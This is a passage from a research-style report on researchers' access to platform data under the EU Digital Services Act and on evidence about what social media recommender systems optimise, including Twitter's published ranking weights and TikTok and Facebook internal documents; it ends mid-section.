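Article 40(12), which has applied since 2023, lets researchers ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see in its app or on its website, such as posts and view counts. Article 40(4) lets them apply to a national regulator for data that the platform doesn't publish. This second route opened in October 2025, after the European Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a law that fills in the details of another law. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, decides most requests for non-public data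 because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The table compares the two routes, based on the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, and Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026).

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
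| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, with or without an institution | Researchers without commercial interests who belong to a research organisation |
| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, or judging how well platforms reduce those risks |
| Duty to publish the results | No | Yes, free of charge |

Public data reveal little about anyone's feed. A view count shows how many times people watched a video, but not who they were, what they had watched before or which other videos the system could have recommended but didn't. An auditor of recommender systems therefore needs non-public data, but Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough.

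Researchers can use either route only to study systemic risks. These include illegal content and negative effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). This suits an auditor who judges feeds by users' wellbeing, but one who wants to show only that users dislike what they see would have to connect that dislike to one of the listed risks.

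### One request, step by step

Suppose that a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether TikTok keeps recommending dieting videos to teenagers who have pressed "Not interested". The team would like three months of viewing records from a random sample of teenagers, along with the results of any experiments TikTok has run on the button. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the request would go as follows:

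1. The team works out what to ask for. TikTok has to publish a catalogue of its data, but the catalogue can be incomplete, and researchers can request data that it leaves out.
2. Each member proves that they belong to a research organisation and declares that they have no commercial interest in the project. The team discloses its funding, promises to publish the results and explains how it will keep the data secure. Because viewing records are personal data, it also names a legal basis for using them and assesses the privacy risks. It has to justify the amount of data too, so a request for every European teenager's history would probably fail if a sample would do.
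3. The team applies through an online portal. It can send the application to the Dutch regulator, which gives an initial assessment, or straight to Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator makes the decision in both cases.
4. Within 80 working days, Coimisiún na Meán either explains why it cannot proceed or sends TikTok a reasoned request. This is a formal demand that describes the data, sets the dates when access starts and ends, and lays down the conditions. The regulator can take longer if it gives reasons.
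5. TikTok can ask for changes on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities, for example by exposing trade secrets. Article 40 gives it 15 days to object and the regulator another 15 to decide.
6. If TikTok disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The two sides then have 20 working days to begin and up to 40 to finish. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.
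7. The team gets access. TikTok may send it the data or, if the regulator requires it, provide them in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what researchers do. TikTok also has to supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It can't restrict standard analysis tools or demand that the team delete data unless the reasoned request allows this.

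If everyone used all the time available, these steps would take 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or about eight months. An extension at the fourth step or a court case would add to that.

### Can researchers ask for the ranking weights?

The delegated act's preamble gives examples of data that researchers can request. They cover some of what an auditor of recommender systems would want:

| Data | Wording in the preamble |
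|---|---|
| Exposure logs (what each user saw) | "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" |
| Ranking signals (what the system uses to personalise) | "data used to personalise recommendations" |
| Experiment results | "the results of A/B tests", under the testing of new features before deployment |
| Predicted probabilities for each post | Not named |
| Weights in the value model | Not named |
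| Candidates that the ranking passed over | Not named |

Researchers therefore have a clear basis for requesting exposure logs, signals and experiment results. For weights, predictions and rejected candidates, they would have to rely on a broader phrase in the same list, "data related to content recommendations". It seems fair to read that phrase as covering them, since the weights help decide which posts a feed recommends and, according to the preamble, the list contains current examples and may change. But no regulator appears to have ruled on such a request.

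A platform would probably object that its weights are trade secrets. According to the preamble, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. For example, a regulator might let a team study the weights only in a secure environment. The team would then need a way to publish its results without revealing the weights, perhaps by reporting that a reply counts for more than a like but not by how much.

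Rejected candidates and predicted probabilities may be harder to get because a platform can object that the data don't exist. If TikTok deletes its predictions after ranking a feed, the Dutch team can't get the predictions from last March.

The wording on experiments is also open to dispute, because a platform might claim that a new set of weights isn't a new feature. If that kept tests of new weights from auditors, they would lose important evidence. When satisfaction and retention move in opposite directions in a test, unlike in Meta's Reels test, the version the company keeps could show whether it puts satisfaction or retention first. Auditors would therefore need a record of which version it kept as well as the test results.

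### What counts as data?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data" (Annabell, 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*). Annabell examined ten submissions that companies made when the Commission consulted on the draft delegated act in late 2024, covering 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines that then had to comply. Amazon and Booking.com argued that data should mean only raw quantitative datasets, whereas X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data, for instance by building tools to log something they don't already record.

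Annabell argues that platforms can exploit the missing definition to limit what researchers get. The platforms' data catalogues already differ widely. Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and research interfaces, while TikTok lists mainly quantitative measures. The online fashion shop Zalando offers the widest range, including material on A/B tests and moderation.

A narrow definition of data would especially hinder researchers studying a recommender's objective. It would cover a table of A/B test results but could exclude a memo explaining why a team launched one version and dropped another, because the memo is not a quantitative dataset. The delegated act requires platforms to provide documentation that explains the requested data, which might include a description of the ranking system but probably not the memo.

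Meta's objection is partly reasonable, because building a new logging system for every applicant would be expensive. But it also means that a platform can prevent researchers from answering a question, such as whether users are satisfied, by never collecting the data.

Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites research warning that people whom platforms have refused broad access may not know enough to specify what they need. Catalogues are supposed to help, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called them underdeveloped and superficial in a September 2026 talk, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

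Privacy law is another possible source of dispute. The delegated act partly resolves it by treating a reasoned request as a legal obligation to share personal data, which makes it harder for a platform to refuse by citing the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The guidelines have no section on Article 40, so they leave applicants' questions about access largely unresolved.

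The guidelines do give auditors something new to check. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The EDPB says that platforms should not nudge users away from this feed and should stop collecting data to profile them while it is on. An auditor could partly test this by switching a test account to that feed, watching videos on a new subject, and then using the account holder's right of access to see whether the platform had added the subject to the account's inferred interests.

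### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team was among the first to apply for non-public data. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026.

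The application failed on five of seven criteria. The team had not adequately justified the data and period it requested, shown sufficient security, or explained what it would publish and how that would protect personal data. It had also said too little about its independence from commercial interests. It failed the fifth criterion, the researchers' status, because the proof that both universities employed them full time was in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and wrongly assumed that Dutch rather than Irish administrative law would govern the decision.

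This was one early application, and Goanta and Iamnitchi say they applied too soon, before the regulators had published much guidance. A better-prepared request might succeed, but it would take more preparation than a grant application, since they had followed the standards that had won them research grants. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

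By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Irish law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it expected Ireland's first reasoned request before long. In mid-September, according to Bruns, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any application. So almost eleven months after the portal opened, researchers had obtained no data through this route, and therefore no findings about any recommender.

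Slow regulators are only part of the explanation. Weller described strict security standards, a separate application for each platform and several rounds of questions before a regulator considers approval. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding but need funding to get through the application. Teams at large universities with legal departments are therefore the most likely to succeed, though other teams may have questions that are more awkward for platforms.

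Researchers' success in getting public data varies by platform. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues explain in *From Policy to Practice* that the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory has monitored researchers' access since early 2024. Researchers report their own applications to its tracker. According to Bruns's notes on another talk, X rejected about three quarters of the applications reported for it, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers with a grievance may be more likely to report, but that wouldn't easily explain why the two platforms differ so much.

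### What the research interfaces leave out

Researchers who successfully apply for public data usually get access to a research API, which lets their programs search a platform's posts. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) checked how much of a real feed these APIs include. They ran sock puppets on Instagram before the 2024 US election and on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, many of them political. When they searched for the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research APIs, they found about half of the Instagram posts and three quarters of the TikTok ones.

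The Instagram figure is out of date because Meta has widened access. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current threshold would exclude only about 2.5% of the recommended posts in the study.

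The missing TikTok videos are a more lasting problem. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the recommended videos were no longer available on TikTok itself, because someone had deleted them, made them private or taken them down. These losses could account for nearly all of the quarter of videos that the interface lacked. Only 54% of the political videos were still online, compared with 79% of the others.

An auditor who relied on the interface could therefore underestimate how political a feed had been. Suppose that 30% of the videos TikTok recommended were political, and that they disappeared at these rates:

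political share of what remains = (0.30 × 0.54) ÷ (0.30 × 0.54 + 0.70 × 0.79) ≈ 23%

Videos that break a platform's rules are probably more likely to disappear. Someone studying whether TikTok promotes dangerous diets could find little evidence of it after moderators had removed the worst videos, even if TikTok had already recommended them to millions of people. TikTok's terms make this harder to correct by requiring researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever the interface no longer provides.

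The interfaces also leave out much of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, Meta's interface provided 100 of the 236 data fields that the website sent to the browser. In an earlier comparison that Bekavac and Mayer cite, TikTok's provided 32 of 186. Some missing fields appear to record content warnings or whether the platform had demoted a post, which would be useful to an auditor. But Bekavac and Mayer had to guess the fields' meanings from their names, and many may be trivial, so these counts don't measure how much useful information is missing.

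Delays and query limits also restrict research. TikTok's view counts can be up to ten days old, and new videos can take two days to appear. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week. These limits matter more to someone trying to see how a video spreads in its first hours than to someone studying last year's election.

An auditor can use such flaws to support a request for non-public data, because the delegated act lets applicants justify asking for data that is also available elsewhere with evidence that the other source is unreliable. Bekavac and Mayer's study provides some evidence of this kind.

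### Enforcement over access

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. About €40 million of it was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on a US House committee released the decision, presenting it as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling, who have analysed the decision, are not neutral, since both work on projects that press for or monitor data access, but the figures they cite come from the decision.

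For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees handled requests, all part time. It often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. The access it granted was equivalent to a product anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

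The Commission also settled several disputes about access to public data. Researchers do not need to belong to an institution or live in the EU, and platforms can't charge them. They can study how people use a platform as well as how its systems work. X had argued for a narrower definition of research on systemic risks, which would have excluded, for example, studies of foreign influence campaigns.

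In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised faster screening, free access and new terms that let eligible researchers scrape public data (collect it automatically from the site). According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make these changes, and an external audit will follow. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. Researchers will be able to assess the changes themselves from early 2027, when X should have made them.

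Meta and TikTok face similar charges. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both had imposed burdensome procedures on researchers and given them incomplete or unreliable data, as Bekavac and Mayer report. Meta has since agreed to binding commitments in response to other findings announced that month, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Those commitments, which the Commission announced on 30 November 2026, make it easier for users to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, but don't resolve the complaint about researchers' access to data.

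All of these cases concern public data. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing access to non-public data, but it can act against a platform for refusing a reasoned request only after a regulator has sent one. It is unclear whether researchers can enforce their rights themselves. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, X has challenged a German court ruling that would force it to share data with researchers. Peers writes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue large platforms for breaking the DSA.

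### Scraping and test accounts

Researchers can collect data themselves instead of waiting for a platform to provide it, but most platforms' terms forbid scraping and fake accounts. In the X decision, the Commission found that a contractual ban on collecting public data directly contradicts Article 40(12). Qualified researchers don't need permission before collecting this data, although a platform may block a scraper until the researcher running it shows that they qualify.

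The decision gives less certain protection to sock puppets. Bekavac and Mayer argue that posts in the For You and Explore feeds are public because the platforms recommend them to strangers. That is a good argument for the right to collect the posts, but an auditor also needs to record which posts one account received and in what order, and has to create a false identity to do so. A platform could claim that Article 40(12) covers neither the record nor the false identity.

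The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, is still deciding how to handle researchers' access to platform data. In September 2026, a taskforce set up by the public body Smart Data Research UK concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data, and set out steps towards a secure system of access, according to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work. Meta has agreed to such protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, and the British government expects similar ones in the UK.

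The United States has no equivalent of Article 40, so researchers there depend mostly on their own scraping, test accounts and volunteers. The risk of prosecution has fallen since Sandvig and colleagues worried about it in 2014. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the federal computer-crime law, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a judge ruled that creating fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination would not be a crime under that law merely because it broke the sites' terms. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

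Breaking a platform's terms can still lead to a lawsuit or a ban. In 2022 a US federal court found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts created by its contractors. A platform has less reason to sue a university team running 50 bots than to sue a business, but the team has usually accepted similar terms.

Platforms have also acted against people who study them. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had donated the political advertisements they saw. Marsh and Seiling mention that it also threatened the German research group AlgorithmWatch that year. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed. Even if a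 small organisation wins such a case, it may have to spend research money on lawyers.

American academics can also apply for both kinds of data, since applicants don't have to be based in the EU. Their research must help explain risks in the EU, and their requests for non-public data would join the same queue in Dublin.

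## What do published code, internal documents and regulators' findings say about the objective?

Researchers waiting for non-public data can already read a good deal of material from inside platforms. X has published ranking code, leaks and lawsuits have exposed internal documents, and the DSA requires large platforms to report on the risks they create. The European Commission has also published summaries of investigations in which it read documents that outsiders can't. This material bears on the objective more directly than a test account's feed does, but each item dates from a particular time and concerns a particular level of the optimisation stack. For example, a scoring formula describes the ranking, while a memo about which experiment to launch describes the business goal behind it.

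### Twitter's weights in 2023

Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Social Media Today reported that the company chose not to release "training data or model weights". Model weights are the numbers a trained neural network uses to turn a user's history into predicted probabilities. Within days, outsiders found a different set of weights, those of the value model. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics credits Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, with finding them in a readme, a text file that explains the code. The table shows the value model's weights, most of which Social Media Today also listed.

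| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| User replies and the author responds | 75 |
| User replies | 13.5 |
| User opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| User opens the conversation and likes or replies | 11 |
| User opens the conversation and stays for at least two minutes | 10 |
| User reposts | 1 |
| User likes | 0.5 |
| User watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
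| User gives negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| User reports the post | −369 |

The formula multiplies each reaction's weight by its predicted probability, so a reaction with a large weight can still add little to a score if it is rare. People reply much less often than they like, but with these weights, replies add more to scores than likes do if they are more than 1/27 as common. Among the 961 likes, reposts and replies that Epstein and colleagues analysed, about 65 were replies. At the 2023 weights, those replies would add about 880 points, and the likes at most 448. The comparison is rough, because the ranking uses predicted rather than actual reactions and X had probably changed its weights by then. Still, it suggests that the formula favoured posts that provoke conversation, even after allowing for how rarely people reply. Angry replies earned as many points as friendly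 ones unless the system predicted that someone would complain.

The code is easy to misread. One widely shared list, which Social Media Today reproduced, gave likes a weight of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1, almost the reverse of the order in the readme. Those numbers appear to come from the code that searches for candidates, not from the final ranking. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics took the readme to mean that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but in the table it is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes.

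The same list included a two- to fourfold boost for subscribers to Twitter Blue, the platform's paid service. This promotes posts because their authors pay, whether or not readers engage with them or want to see them. It is the clearest sign in the 2023 code that revenue could affect the ranking directly.

Twitter's ranking formula apparently did not include a prediction of whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this, arguing that ranking by such signals promotes trashy content that people can't help looking at. But the formula still included a measure of time spent, with staying in a conversation for two minutes counting 20 times as much as a like.

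The readme is good evidence of how Twitter's engineers weighted reactions in spring 2023, but not of why they chose those weights. They may have found that replies bring people back to the platform, or believed that conversation is good for users. Outsiders also could not confirm that the live feed used the published numbers.

### What X changed in 2026

The code X released in January 2026 had dropped "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to X documentation quoted by PPC Land. A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer designed, such as the number of times a user has liked an author's posts. X now feeds the user's history of reactions to a neural network, which learns which patterns matter. This makes the code simpler but less informative to an auditor, because the learned patterns exist only in the trained model and can't be read in the code the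 way an engineer's rules can.

X also changed its list of predictions. Its 2026 ranking predicts whether a user will pause on a post. In 2023, the Knight Institute had welcomed the absence of this kind of signal. An auditor who still relied on the 2023 formula would miss the change.

Elon Musk had promised monthly releases of the code. The first came on 20 January and the next major one on 15 May, according to a software developer's walkthrough (nisalrenuja, 2026). According to xAI's documentation, the May version added sources for advertisements and account suggestions, and signals about "brand safety", which usually means whether an advertiser would object to appearing beside a post. Advertisers' interests therefore enter the system somewhere, but the list of changes doesn't show whether they affect the order of ordinary posts.

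The May documentation gave no values for the weights, but X may have published them elsewhere. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a version of the code with about sixty predicted reactions and a weight for each. A like again counts for 0.5, which the post describes as the lowest weight of any positive signal. If this reading is right, outsiders can once more see how X weights reactions relative to each other, but they still can't see the probability the live model assigns to each reaction.

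### Rebuilding a ranking to compare objectives

Outsiders don't have X's trained models and data, so they can't run its ranking on real feeds. Researchers who want to compare objectives have to train substitutes, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for their simulated platform. In a related paper, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics and Engagement Maximization on Social Media*, Bouchaud used similar models to compare several ways of ranking tweets written by members of parliament. Ranking for engagement made the members' audiences less politically diverse and widened the gaps in reach between parties.

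With a rebuilt ranking, a researcher can change the objective while keeping the users, the posts and the predictions the same. If the feed then contains more of something, the new objective caused the increase. An outsider can almost never establish such a cause on a live platform.

A simulated ranking may leave out the reactions that matter most in the real one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation added the probability of a like to the probability of a retweet. In Twitter's formula, those reactions had two of the smallest weights, and a reply counted for far more than either. Including replies in the simulation might amplify different posts, such as ones that users dislike enough to argue with. To test this, researchers would need enough recorded replies to predict them well, but replies are scarce in donated data.

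### What TikTok and Facebook told their own staff

Internal documents can reveal the goal behind a formula. In December 2021 the New York Times described "TikTok Algo 101", a document that TikTok's engineers had written to explain the feed to non-technical colleagues. TikTok confirmed that it was genuine. It contained a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

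P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the user's expected watch time, and V is the value TikTok gives each reaction. The newspaper did not report numbers for any of these, so the formula shows that watch time counted but not how heavily.

The document is more informative about the goal. It stated that TikTok wanted more daily active users and pursued them through retention and time spent. This is strong evidence of how the company's engineers understood their task in 2021, but it doesn't prove they were working against users, because people also return to things they are glad to have used. However, Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that neither retention nor time spent can distinguish a viewer who is glad to have watched from one who can't stop.

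Facebook's internal documents include actual weights. In 2018 the company reorganised its feed around a metric called "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, according to documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) report in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, written for a German think tank, that critics blamed the emoji weight for spreading misinformation and violent content. They add that Facebook eventually reversed the change, and users then received less problematic content.

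This evidence is rare because a company changed a weight and the feed changed with it. But it concerns one weight among many, and the public account relies on leaked documents rather than data that anyone can reanalyse.

The leak also showed that Facebook put its engagement metric, MSI, ahead of reducing misinformation in one decision. In 2020 employees proposed extending a change that had reduced misinformation about health and politics. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to launch it widely if it materially reduced MSI. The ranking formula alone could not have revealed this priority. The memo covers only this decision, however, and Facebook has since revised its ranking many times.

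### What the companies knew about harm

Lawsuits over harm to young people have revealed more documents, mostly about what companies knew. In October 2024, the US broadcaster NPR read passages that Kentucky's attorney general had failed to black out properly in a complaint against TikTok. According to these passages, TikTok tested a tool that prompted teenagers to limit their screen time, and their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce the time spent. TikTok said the complaint quoted its documents selectively.

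A court filing made public in November 2025 describes a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said its method was flawed. If the result is right, it shows an effect of Facebook as a whole, but not how much of that effect comes from the feed.

Bloomberg reported in August 2026 on a confidential TikTok review that relates more directly to the ranking. TikTok had developed changes to prevent the feed from repeatedly showing people harmful subjects, and had withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Martin recounts that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators have since demanded an explanation from TikTok.

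A/B tests normally include a control group, because it is hard to tell whether a new design works if everyone gets it at once. The review shows that TikTok had recognised repeated exposure as a problem by early 2022 and had begun to test a remedy, but it can't show that the missing protection would have saved him. TikTok may therefore have measured how much the protection changed people's feeds, and a vetted researcher could request such results under Article 40.

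Documents from lawsuits need careful reading because lawyers choose the ones that help their case, and one manager's remark may not reflect the company's policy. But when companies write internal reports, they have little reason to exaggerate the harm they cause, so a document that records a measured result deserves more trust than a striking sentence from a chat.

### What European law makes platforms publish

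Leaks are a matter of luck, whereas the DSA requires regular disclosure. Four of its articles matter most to an auditor of recommender systems:

- Under Article 27, platforms have to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them.
- Under Article 34, the largest platforms have to assess each year the systemic risks they create, including how the design of their recommender systems influences those risks.
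- Under Article 35, they have to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.
- Under Article 37, they have to pay for an independent audit every year, which checks whether they have met their duties under the act.

Platforms must also publish the risk assessments and audit reports, although they can remove confidential information. None of the four articles explicitly requires a platform to publish its weights or name the metric it uses to decide A/B tests. A platform could probably satisfy Article 27 by saying that it considers watch time, likes and follows, and that watch time usually matters most.

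Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that vague rules could lead to "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. They proposed that auditors turn each broad risk into a scenario they can test. For example, "harm to mental wellbeing" might become the hypothesis that a video feed shows a young adult in a personal crisis too much material about self-harm. The auditor would then choose how to test this, such as with a test account or a survey, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

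*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok deals with "Concentrated Content", its term for repeated videos on a similar theme. In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. Outsiders can therefore show, without a leak, that TikTok knew of this risk by 2025.

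It is much harder to find out how large TikTok thinks the risk is, because TikTok gives one set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It rates the category as medium-high before its protective measures and medium after them. Isola points out that the report contains little about how often TikTok recommends similar videos after a first viewing, whether they become more extreme, or whether such sequences keep people watching.

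TikTok's evidence for the improvement also doesn't show whether its main protection works. That protection is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to break up runs of similar, permitted videos. But to support its lower rating, TikTok counts the videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola notes, those removals can't show whether someone still receives a fifth permitted video in a row on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people use its controls but not what the controls achieve, and it doesn't state how much repetition the dispersion models allow.

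### How informative are the 2026 reports?

Platforms have begun to publish their 2026 risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews those available by 1 December and traces four topics through the filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Child safety was the dominant topic, and most companies now compare their protections with the EU's guidelines on minors. None of the four topics is about what a ranking maximises.

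Some numbers in the reports sound impressive but are hard to interpret. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports show how companies perform against the risks the DSA lists, not whether they are keeping people safe.

The independent audits can be more critical, even though platforms pay for them. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But an auditor checking legal duties could give a feed a good rating without asking whether the company would give up some watch time to satisfy its users.

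Tech Policy Press, which published the review, has put the reports into a library that people can search with an AI assistant. This could help auditors see how a company's wording changes from year to year. But the search matches exact words, so someone who looks for "rabbit hole" could miss TikTok's discussion of "Concentrated Content".

The Commission has started to penalise weak risk assessments, fining the shopping platform Temu €200 million in 2026. According to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining risks specific to its own service, including whether its recommender amplified illegal products. The fine may encourage other companies to measure what their feeds do, but they could also write longer reports with no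 better evidence.

### The Commission's findings on feed design

So far in 2026, the Commission has published three sets of preliminary findings on the design of social media feeds. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission then confirms its findings, it may fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

| | TikTok, 6 February | Facebook and Instagram, 10 July | TikTok, 6 November |
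|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Addictive design | Addictive design | Rabbit holes in the For You feed |
| Features at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | The same | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |
| Proposed change to the recommender | "Adapting" it, without public detail | Making it "less engagement-oriented" | More weight for explicit preferences, and no use of viewing time |

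*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence for the first case: TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its answers to the Commission's questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The European Commission argued that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Donated records give some support to the first sign, since the TikTok users whom Yang and colleagues classed as highly likely to be addicted also opened the app more often. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

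The evidence against Meta is of the same kind. The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta ignored information about minors' use at night and about how its optimisation of formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to compulsive use. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram is still under way. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Meta findings contestable and the findings themselves largely strategic and symbolic.

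Both cases cover the recommender together with other features. If TikTok turned off autoplay and people used it less, that wouldn't show whether the ranking had been choosing the right videos. The November findings are more useful for auditing the objective because they focus on the ranking itself.

### Evidence and remedies in the rabbit-hole case

For the November findings, investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including ones from trends such as "what I eat in a day". This made their task harder because they had to show that harm could come from repetition alone. According to Martin, one official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

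The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce risks whatever their intentions. The Commission can therefore win its case by showing that the feed's repetition endangers people and that TikTok's protections don't work, even if it never establishes what TikTok set out to maximise.

The Commission concluded that TikTok's ranking puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while.

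These conclusions are hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' audit, in which the button sharply reduced cooking videos even though the bots watched each one before rejecting it. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the topic sometimes came back when Kaplan's accounts began watching it again. The subjects differed too, and TikTok may handle sadness and body image differently from cooking. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement yet because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026).

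The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. Without viewing time, a feed could no longer narrow just because someone lingered on sad videos, as the Wall Street Journal's bot did. But most people seldom tell a feed what they want, so TikTok would have to depend heavily on likes, follows and searches. Likes are also a form of engagement, and someone who keeps liking sad videos could still end up with a feed full of them.

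The remedy would change what the ranking uses, but not necessarily the goal TikTok's managers pursue. They could remove viewing time from the formula and still keep whichever new version of the ranking brought people back most often. Regular tests would guard against this only if they measured how much unwanted or harmful repetition people receive and someone outside TikTok saw the results.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Because the rule would only forbid relying "solely" on engagement, a platform might argue that it complied by adding one survey-based prediction with a small weight. An outsider would need to know that weight to judge whether children's feeds had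 really changed.

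## Can an effect seen from outside be traced to the objective?

A regulator who knew the weights in a children's feed could work out what the ranking favours. Outsiders usually have to infer the weights from the posts the feed shows. This raises the problem of identification, which is whether the available data could in principle single out one explanation. If two explanations predict the same feeds, collecting more feeds won't distinguish between them.

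### What the observer sees

A recommender with a value model ranks posts in two steps:

score of post i = w₁p₁(i) + w₂p₂(i) + w₃p₃(i) + …

feed = the k posts with the highest scores in the candidate pool C

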